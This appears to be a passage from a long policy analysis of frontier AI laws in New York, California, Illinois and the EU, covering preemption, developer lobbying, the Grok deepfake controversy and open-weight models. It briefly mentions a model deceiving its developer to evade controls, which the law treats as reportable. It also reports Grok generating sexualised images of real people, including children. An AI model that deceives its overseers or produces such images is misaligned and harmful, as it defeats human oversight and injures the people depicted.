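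The amended law has no such ban. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it can release the model whatever they show. The only remaining limit is that the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability is therefore a legal risk only if the developer has promised not to release such models.

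New York also narrowed what developers must report. Under the original bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, within 72 hours if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law has a much shorter reporting deadline than California's SB 53, but under both laws a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

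Before the signing, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the Californian wording would require disclosure only after harm had occurred. This is nearly right, but the wording also requires disclosure before any harm if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

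The lost ban probably matters more than the cut in fines, which attracted attention because it was so large. Neither version of New York's law would have made it expensive for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue to break the rules once. The original $10 million fine would have been 0.1% of its revenue, and the new $1 million fine is 0.01%. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million under its AI Act.

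Smaller developers gained more. Under the original bill, a start-up with little revenue that had spent $200 million training frontier models would have had all the duties. Under the amended law, it must still publish a basic report on each new model and disclose critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. All three states' laws also set fines only for large developers, so they set none for a start-up that fails to report an incident.

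New York also dropped distilled models from its law. These are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and legislators had included them partly to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

Some of the removed requirements could return without new legislation. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises the new oversight office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could arguably use this power to make developers report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, but could hardly use it to restore the ban on releasing dangerous models.

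### Why New York softened its bill

A race to the bottom can happen only if developers can escape a strict state's rules by moving. New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, even in part, and "deploy" includes making a model available for others to use. The Act therefore covers a developer with a Delaware charter and offices in Texas once it offers its model to New Yorkers. Illinois requires large developers to register on similar grounds.

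SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the law may apply outside California, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state laws do not. Most of the major developers are in California, so SB 53 already covered them in any case.

New York could therefore gain little by imitating Nevada, which attracts company charters with its lenient company law. A developer that moved its headquarters to New York would still have to follow SB 53 if it kept serving Californians, and leaving New York would not exempt it from the RAISE Act. A state competing for developers would also probably have set fines below California's $1 million or a deadline longer than its 15 days, but New York's final law is stricter on both.

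Hochul may still have wanted to be seen as friendly to the industry. Her spokesperson said she was at the forefront of the "innovation economy", and Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, thanked her for positioning New York as home to a vibrant AI ecosystem. But the accounts of the negotiations by Lapowsky, Route Fifty and MultiState name no developer that threatened to leave or offered to come.

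There is better evidence of lobbying. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. A political fund financed by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, the week Hochul's proposal became known. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

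This evidence has limits. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations influenced her, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's anonymous sources also said Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had asked for, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Lobbying by national groups may explain the difference, or Hochul may have found it easiest to adopt a law that another governor had already signed.

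Hochul explained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair objection to the ban on releasing models, because developers would have had to guess what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. It does not explain the lower fines, since a $1 million fine is no more specific than a $10 million one.

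The threat of federal preemption may also have contributed to New York's alignment with California. Hochul made her proposal in the week President Trump promised "One Rulebook" for AI, and she signed the bill eight days after his executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her describing the law as part of a "unified benchmark" with California. Alignment made the law easier to defend, because two large states with nearly the same law are a poor example of a confusing patchwork. But this explanation rests mainly on timing, and Illinois added an audit requirement seven months later under the same threat.

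Lobbying and the convenience of a common text explain New York's retreat better than competition for developers does. Overlap still played a part, because California's SB 53 gave Hochul a respectable alternative to signing the stricter bill. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling. But without SB 53 to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the bill and left New York without any such law.

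Lapowsky considered a New York copy of SB 53 largely redundant, because developers already had the same duties in California. The main addition would be that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. That power would matter if California's attorney general were slow, short of staff or reluctant to confront a major local employer, because New York's could act without waiting.

### When a federal standard can replace a state's

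All three laws contain an equivalence clause, which lets developers follow a federal standard instead of certain state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how the clauses work. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. After that, meeting the standard counts as complying with the state's rule, and breaching it violates state law.

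Letting developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's does little harm if the federal standard is as strict and the state's attorney general can still sue over violations. It can even strengthen the federal standard, because otherwise voluntary federal guidance becomes binding under state law on any developer that chooses it.

The result depends on the official who decides whether a federal standard is substantially equivalent to New York's. Suppose Washington requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of confirming it. New York's 72 hours start earlier, once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An official who wants to avoid a dispute with Washington could still designate the federal standard because both deadlines are 72 hours.

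A developer that has chosen the federal standard might find good reason on 1 March to believe that its model caused a death, and confirm it on 20 April. New York's rule would have required a report by 4 March, but the federal standard lets the developer wait until 23 April, 50 days later. If New York objects, the developer can lawfully ignore it. For incident reporting, developers can now choose one regulator's rule instead of having to follow them all, and those that prefer to report late will choose the federal standard.

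New York would at least receive the report on 23 April, because its clause requires developers to send copies of their federal reports to the state. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has no such requirement, so California might never receive the report under a similar designation.

The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. Illinois's clause also covers the safety framework and the audit, so a poor designation there could do more damage. For example, Illinois might accept a federal scheme whose auditors read only what a developer has published, although its own law gives auditors access to unredacted documents. The developer could then avoid the closer inspection.

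Illinois sets a higher bar for accepting a federal standard. Under the Senate's version, the standard must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. But a developer that follows such a standard is treated as complying with "this Act". Read literally, this could cover the Act's whistleblower protections, even if the federal standard has none. Morrison Foerster mentions only the framework, audit and reporting duties, which is the more cautious reading.

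Three states each decide whether to designate a federal standard, which reduces the danger of a bad designation. If California accepted a weak federal standard, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred. This protection would fail if all three states gave in to the same federal pressure. California and New York must also withdraw a designation when the federal standard no longer qualifies. That requirement helps if Washington later relaxes the standard, but it helps less if the standard was too weak from the start, because the state agency that designated it would have to admit its own mistake.

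The states have had little to designate so far. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, and the voluntary framework that the White House ordered in June concerns early access to models. The administration had also kept the framework's text secret, so state officials could not have compared it with their own rules.

Under another exception, which requires no finding of equivalence, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. For instance, a contract might forbid a developer to reveal the result of a classified test that SB 53 would otherwise require it to summarise. The contract would prevail even if the government had done nothing about the danger. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, so closer cooperation with Washington could leave less for the public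 to read.

A separate Illinois bill would have given developers a wider choice. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would have counted as complying with one of the bill's main duties if it agreed to follow the safety and security requirements in the EU's code of practice or, on certain conditions, made an agreement with a federal agency. Developers could therefore have chosen between state, EU and federal requirements, and the protection would have been only as good as the weakest of the three.

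States have a legal reason to include equivalence clauses. A court can find that a federal law displaces state laws even without mentioning them, for example because a company could not comply with both. Morrison Foerster describes the clauses as a possible "safety valve" that makes such a ruling less likely. The clauses would not help if Congress explicitly overrode state AI laws.

### What Washington has done

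The executive order of 11 December 2025 tried to weaken state AI laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists several arguments that federal agencies might use in court. One is that New York's disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to speak. Another is that New York's standards in effect control how a developer manages its model worldwide, which could interfere with interstate commerce. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, which may help the state answer the second argument.

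The order also threatens to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The threat could influence a state even if every lawsuit failed. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has on these grounds contested every federal preemption move since the order.

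Colorado has become the test case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer. Colorado's law mainly addresses discrimination by AI systems. The December order opposes such laws on the separate ground that rules on "differential treatment" may force AI models to give false answers. A ruling that struck down Colorado's law on that ground would have little bearing on SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. A broad ruling on interstate commerce would threaten the frontier laws much more.

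The administration's attitude to AI risks changed in the spring. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change to Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the White House had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and concentrated on preempting state laws. In June it ordered the voluntary framework for early access and imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

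None of the three state laws would have allowed this. A state can fine a developer for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, but it cannot order a model off the market because the model is dangerous. The original RAISE Act came closest because it banned releases that create an unreasonable risk. The administration called state transparency laws onerous, but it exercised a much greater power over a developer than any of those laws provides.

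SB 53 is also more predictable than the June controls. Developers can read it a year in advance, and it imposes the same duties on every competitor above the revenue threshold. The government imposed the June controls in a letter to a single company. Acting that quickly helps when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, since a state that relies on annual frameworks and fines can do little in the first week. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it would treat another developer's model the same way.

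These federal steps are weak evidence for either prediction. Washington became stricter because of what a new model could do, not because California or New York had acted first. It also had the legal power to act alone, so it did not need to worry that developers would move to a more lenient state.

### The argument over preemption

Congress has come closer to copying the states. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes it as building on the framework the states had developed. The draft would also preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The first federal car-emission standards were based on California's in much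 the same way, but Congress let California keep a stricter standard of its own.

Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws are expensive to follow. *Most States Are Regulating AI* gives the example of a single model that might need a bias audit in Colorado, a watermark in California and incident reports in New York. States considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, by Goodwin's count. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, Trump's order adds that the burden is heaviest for start-ups.

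The number of bills exaggerates the problem, since only about one in nine of those introduced in 2025 became law. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) also questions whether state policies are as inconsistent as the White House suggests. The complaint is particularly weak for the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours of suspecting it will usually meet all three deadlines. Few start-ups train models with 10²⁶ calculations, and those that do are exempt from the heaviest duties until their revenue passes $500 million. The complaint is stronger for laws on matters such as hiring and labelling, which affect many more companies and differ more from state to state.

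Another argument is that states copy one another's mistakes. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* cites a California law requiring large platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked legislators to fix it before it took effect, warning of unintended consequences and threats to privacy, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street generally opposes such mandates, but the example shows a real weakness of the upward ratchet, which is that a rule can spread before anyone knows whether it works. A national law would not solve this, because Congress can make the same mistake for the whole country at once.

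In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer argues for a national framework because states are importing European-style regulation. A related complaint is that if a developer applies California's rules everywhere, voters in Ohio live with a policy their own representatives never approved. But California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, which people in Ohio can also read, and it does not stop Ohio's legislature from regulating models differently.

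Preemption can also be defended on safety grounds, because if states weaken their laws to attract AI companies, only Congress can set a standard that developers cannot escape by moving. Competition for developers is a poor explanation for New York's retreat, the most obvious example to cite, and the threat of preemption may have contributed to it. Even if states were competing to weaken their laws, the remedy would be a federal minimum that they could exceed, like the one Barzuza suggests for company law. A federal maximum would stop Illinois from requiring an audit and would not make lenient states any stricter.

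Opponents reply that preemption would replace working state laws with a federal system that might be weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. He wants Congress to fix the draft rather than abandon it.

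Preemption would also stop states from trying ideas that other states have rejected. Outside audits failed to become law in two large states before Illinois adopted them. If Congress had set a single national rule after SB 53 passed, it might well have left audits out, and nobody would have learned whether they find anything. From 2028, Illinois can provide some evidence, and other states can then decide whether to copy the requirement.

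The case for keeping several state overseers is weaker if they all miss the same incidents. Because the laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, a developer whose weights are stolen may have nothing to report in California, New York or Illinois until someone is hurt. Replacing three identical state rules with one identical federal rule would barely reduce what developers must disclose. But it would remove the state enforcers, so much would depend on whether the federal enforcer had the staff and the will to act. Congress could keep the state enforcers by setting a common standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it too.

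Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the state patchwork to survive but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. The New York and Illinois laws also take effect in January 2027. Their most expensive requirement, the Illinois audit, begins a year later, and California's experience with truck makers suggests that companies fight a rule hardest before its main costs arrive.

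## How AI developers respond to strict jurisdictions

New York's AI law covers any developer that serves New Yorkers, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its offices. The company can still change its product for everyone or only where the rule applies, hold the product back, leave the market, or lobby the government to change the rule.

### A game between governments and companies

In their 2025 law article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe these choices as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave, or legally evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the country, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

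They give Google Books as an example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on a "fair use" defence against copyright claims and EU copyright law did not apply. It then made the service available in Europe. Governments sometimes close such gaps. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

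When a government considers regulating companies, there are four possible outcomes. The government may decide not to regulate, companies may comply, some may comply while others evade, or companies may leave. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even for digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond to it.

Whether a developer moves its training abroad to avoid a rule can depend on whether it expects the government to extend the rule there. In an invented example, a developer makes a profit of 30 in a country whose new rule on training would cost it 8. Moving its training abroad would cost 3. If the government tolerates the move, the developer keeps 27, compared with 22 if it stays and complies. If the government extends the rule to training abroad, the developer pays for both the move and the rule and keeps 19. Moving is therefore worthwhile only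 if the chance of an extension is below 62.5%.

Companies can sometimes influence other governments as well. A country that hosts companies avoiding a rule elsewhere gains jobs and exports, while other countries bear much of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory capture, in which companies share their gains with a government that keeps its rules lax. They cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and say that Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Marwala's story about merchants and harbour taxes did not include this competition between governments. But the incentives were mainly about tax, and a country can cut taxes without making a product more dangerous.

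In a summary for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator "to preclude GDPR enforcement". That claim is too strong, because the regulator has fined WhatsApp and Meta heavily, although other regulators had to push it to do so.

Governments could prevent most arbitrage by applying their laws to conduct abroad. But if many of them do so, a company has to follow several laws at once, some of them contradictory. It pays more for legal advice, builds separate versions of its product and loses the savings of selling one version everywhere. This fragmentation can make products worse or more expensive, or drive companies out of some markets.

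Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible results for the world as a whole.

| Result | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree that their differences cost too much | Merger review |
| One government's rule spreads | Companies prefer a single version, and other governments do not mind | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU rule |
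| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

The article predicts fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation on AI, because governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. It also predicts that the EU's rules probably won't spread worldwide. The article categorises the possible outcomes but has no data on how often each occurs, so the forecast rests on a judgement of what governments want.

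Events since then fit the forecast reasonably well. The US government put national security ahead of shared testing when it asked developers to withhold models from British testers. A burst of cooperation may also be coming. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is considering a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over.

The ProMarket piece's reading of American policy has held up less well. It suggested that President Trump's January 2025 order on AI might invite companies to move to the United States for its lighter rules. Less than 18 months later, the same administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Moving to a country for its lenient rules is riskier than it looks because its government can later become stricter.

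### Threats to leave and actual departures

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice, and in July 2026 it explained how its safety work follows the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

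Altman's remark is therefore poor evidence that strict rules drive developers away. It may still have had an effect, because a threat made during drafting can work even if no one carries it out.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law. Lancieri and colleagues do identify an incentive to train outside the EU. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training elsewhere. Training elsewhere to avoid EU copyright law would repeat the Google Books strategy. It would also be hard to detect, since most of the largest developers already train outside the EU for other reasons.

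Companies have withheld products from Europe more often than they have relocated. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features there, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model that could process images, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training. Neither case shows that a developer found a safety test too burdensome.

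The clearest example of a developer leaving is OpenEvidence, a smaller American company whose app answers doctors' clinical questions. It withdrew from the EU and Britain in April 2026. In its notice to users, reproduced in the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the AI Act among other rules. The Act does not apply in Britain, but Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* notes that British guidance has taken a similar approach.

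The company left about three months before the Act's main rules for high-risk uses were due to apply, and the EU postponed those rules in July. If uncertainty was the real reason, a clearer timetable might have kept the app available. But the notice also invited users to "make their voice heard", so the exit also served as lobbying. In September OpenEvidence announced that it was working with Anthropic to reach doctors in poorer countries in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*).

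European doctors lost access to the app. Whether this made patients safer depends on how often the app was wrong and what doctors use instead. A doctor who turns to a general chatbot may get worse answers than before.

### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign the code eight days after it was published. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

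Two weeks later the Commission announced that 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the code of "overreach". No Chinese developer is on the list.

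xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties and rejected the two that apply to every developer. Its objection was evidently not to safety rules as such. For anyone worried about dangerous models, this is a better result than a company signing the chapters on transparency and copyright alone.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice but is still subject to the AI Office's oversight. Signatories, however, can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

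The signatures are evidence that most leading Western developers would rather comply than leave, at least when the rules are flexible. They are weak evidence of whether developers apply the code outside Europe. Several signatories published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing may have changed their practices less than it seems.

Developers have also used one government's policies to influence another's. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, 2025). Lancieri and colleagues describe European companies making a similar argument to shape the AI Act in their favour. Such lobbying costs far less than moving a laboratory, and a company can lobby several governments at once.

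### The response to Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records what governments did up to 16 January. *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (The Herald, 2026), a Reuters summary, extends this to early February.

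| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–3 January | Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation. India tells X to remove the images and report back within 72 hours. |
| 5 January | Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation. |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok. |
| 9 January | xAI limits image tools to paying users. |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia. |
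| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation. xAI announces wider restrictions. |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation. |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens its own investigation. French investigators raid X's Paris office. |

xAI's first change did little, because paying users could still undress women in photographs, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* pointed out. Its second change came after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. On the day itself, X's statement followed the Californian attorney general's announcement, according to the German broadcaster DW. Stronger action by overseers therefore preceded the stronger response, but so many of them acted within a week that nobody can credit the change to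 one.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that under the second change, Grok's account on X would no longer let users in any country edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok would also stop generating images of real people in such clothing, but only where those images are illegal. xAI did not name the countries.

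This supports the earlier point that a rule's reach depends on what it covers, even within one product. A filter based on the user's location would not have protected a woman in Jakarta from someone editing her photograph in Texas. But such a filter has the same limitation for newly generated images, which xAI restricted only locally, so cost and practicality cannot fully explain the difference. Bad publicity about the edited photographs may have mattered more.

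The case also shows that a company with several overseers has to answer to all of them. Ireland's communications minister said that users, not X, were responsible for the images, but X, which has its European base in Ireland, could not use that view to get around Indonesia's block. Malaysia made access conditional on effective safeguards and restored it later in January, after X had added some safeguards. The Philippines, which had also cut off access, agreed to restore it after the developer pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools. Temporary blocks gave these governments leverage that a year-long investigation would not have.

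Having many overseers allowed a faster first response, since Indonesia acted 16 days before the Commission opened its formal investigation. Final decisions have taken much longer. In December, Vergnolle still called the Commission's investigation a critical test of whether the EU can enforce its online-safety law, and asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has.

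It is also unclear how well the restrictions worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still available on Grok. Because the article concerns hosting images rather than generating new ones, it casts more doubt on xAI's moderation than on its limits on image editing.

### Whether the EU's delay is a race to the bottom

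The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Most of the rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

People who predict a race to the bottom could cite this delay as their best example, but it has several possible explanations.

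Companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards and guidelines, but many of these are still being developed, according to White & Case. A manufacturer cannot easily prove that its product meets an unfinished standard. This explains why the EU postponed these rules in particular, but not why the same amendment softened companies' duty to train staff about AI or extended relief for smaller firms to somewhat larger ones.

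In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted on the high-risk rules and nothing on the general-purpose rules, which suggests that lobbying worked best where unfinished standards gave officials another reason to agree.

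**American trade pressure.** The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice, according to Bertuzzi. In February 2025, Vice President Vance had warned against "excessive regulation of the AI sector" at a summit in Paris. But the EU postponed rules that also burden many European manufacturers and employers. If Washington was behind that delay, it did not get relief from the rules behind the code, which stayed on schedule and cover general-purpose models, where most of the largest developers are American.

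**European competitiveness.** A 2024 report requested by the European Commission's president called the AI Act and the GDPR too complex and urged reform, citing a "global AI competition". Lancieri and colleagues treat the report as a sign that governments have become more responsive to companies' complaints. Of the four explanations, this is the closest to a race to the bottom, because it involves relaxing rules for fear of falling behind other economies.

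The EU probably chose which rules to postpone based on which standards were missing, while concern about competitiveness made politicians more willing to postpone those rules and simplify others. Public evidence doesn't clearly separate the effects of these two factors.

A race also requires governments to weaken their rules in response to one another, and there is little sign of that. No other government has clearly done so in response to the delay, and Illinois passed its audit requirement in the same month. The EU has set fixed dates and kept most of the high-risk rules. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, the competitive explanation will look much stronger.

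Much of the EU AI Act went ahead as planned. On 2 August the European Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, along with bans on practices such as manipulative AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Chatbots also had to start telling users that they are not human. Systems already on the market got only four extra months, until 2 December, to mark AI-generated content.

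The amendment also made the Act stricter in places. It banned using AI to create sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent, effective in early December. It gave the AI Office authority over some systems that developers build on their own models and over AI in very large online platforms. Because the amendment delays some rules and adds others, it does not fully match either prediction.

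### Deregulating to keep up

Abiri argues that countries that drop safety rules to win an AI race make themselves less safe. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation". In his view, the case for deregulation depends on the assumptions that a technological lead will last, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that faster innovation makes a country safer.

In an invented example, two countries require safety tests, and each can gain by dropping them, but both end up worse off if both do. If only one drops its tests, it gains a lead worth 3 and its rival loses 3. Each country also loses 2 for every country that drops its tests, because accidents cross borders.

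| | The rival keeps its tests | The rival drops its tests |
|---|---|---|
| A country that keeps its tests gets | 0 | −5 |
| A country that drops its tests gets | 1 | −4 |

Each country is better off by 1 if it drops its tests, whatever its rival does. But if both drop them, neither gains a lead and everyone bears the extra risk, so each ends up at −4 when both could have had 0.

The result depends on the value of the lead. If it were worth 1.5 instead of 3, a country would always be worse off dropping its tests, even if its rival had already dropped its own. Abiri's main evidence is that leads are short. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A few months' advantage would then not justify giving up safeguards that may be difficult to restore.

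There are two good replies to this. A short lead could still be very valuable if the leading country used it to find weaknesses in rivals' computer systems or to speed up its own AI research. Fast imitation also weakens the case for rules in a single country, because a danger its developers avoid may soon appear in a foreign model. Abiri would answer that this is a reason for countries to cooperate. He is probably right, but the example makes cooperation difficult.

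His second claim, that good rules often help innovation, is less secure. As he acknowledges in a footnote, much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. A carmaker told to cut emissions knows what to measure, but an AI developer told to reduce catastrophic risk often doesn't.

The opposing view is that countries with strict rules lose investment and access. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that regulation by America's allies weakens American companies and helps Chinese ones. It cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But the largest gains were in developing countries, where the EU's rules do not apply, and DeepSeek's low costs are a more obvious explanation.

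Tobey, who leads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. He accepts that well-targeted rules can encourage innovation and objects mainly to heavy procedures imposed in advance. OpenEvidence's departure for other markets fits his comparison, but most frontier developers have so far signed the EU's code and stayed.

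The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. A test that costs a large developer a few million dollars is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI. Months of uncertainty about whether a medical app is legal can easily drive a small company away without reducing catastrophic risk. A government worried about competitiveness could therefore reduce this legal uncertainty and keep the tests.

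### Models that anyone can download

xAI could restrict Grok overnight because Grok runs on computers that xAI controls. Developers that publish their models for download give up this control. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot stop them or even know that they have done so.

Releasing a model openly weakens overseers' strongest power, which is to order its withdrawal. If the EU's AI Office found a dangerous fault in a published model, it could order the developer to withdraw it and press European websites to stop distributing it, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already saved. The AI Act exempts openly released models from some paperwork, except for the most advanced ones, so the developer may have had all the usual duties before publication, but those duties do not pass to a user running a copy at home.

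Leaving a market also has less effect if the developer has published the model for download. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for those that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. But anyone elsewhere could download the files and pass them on, so a European willing to break the licence could get them within minutes.

Extending a law across borders, the last step in Lancieri and colleagues' game, works only if regulators can enforce it against foreign companies. As they point out, a company with large physical assets in a country is more exposed to that country's power. If a Chinese developer with no European staff or property refused to pay a fine, the Commission would have difficulty collecting it because there would be little to seize.

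The EU can keep a model out of its market even if the United States allows it, as long as the developer runs the model itself. But once a developer has lawfully published a model in one country, people everywhere can download it. The most lenient country where a capable developer operates can therefore determine what is available in all the others, even though their laws still formally apply.

Regulators can partly overcome this limit. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through hosting companies that regulators can reach. Governments can also regulate what people do with a model. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes applies both to businesses that supply AI systems and to those that use them, but enforcing it against thousands of small apps takes far more work than persuading one developer to change a setting.

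Publishing a model also makes some oversight easier. Any evaluator can test a published model without the developer's permission, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the developer cannot suppress the results. But a warning that comes after release can only help people prepare for the danger. Overseers who want to prevent it have to test the model before release, and they can require that only of developers under their legal authority.
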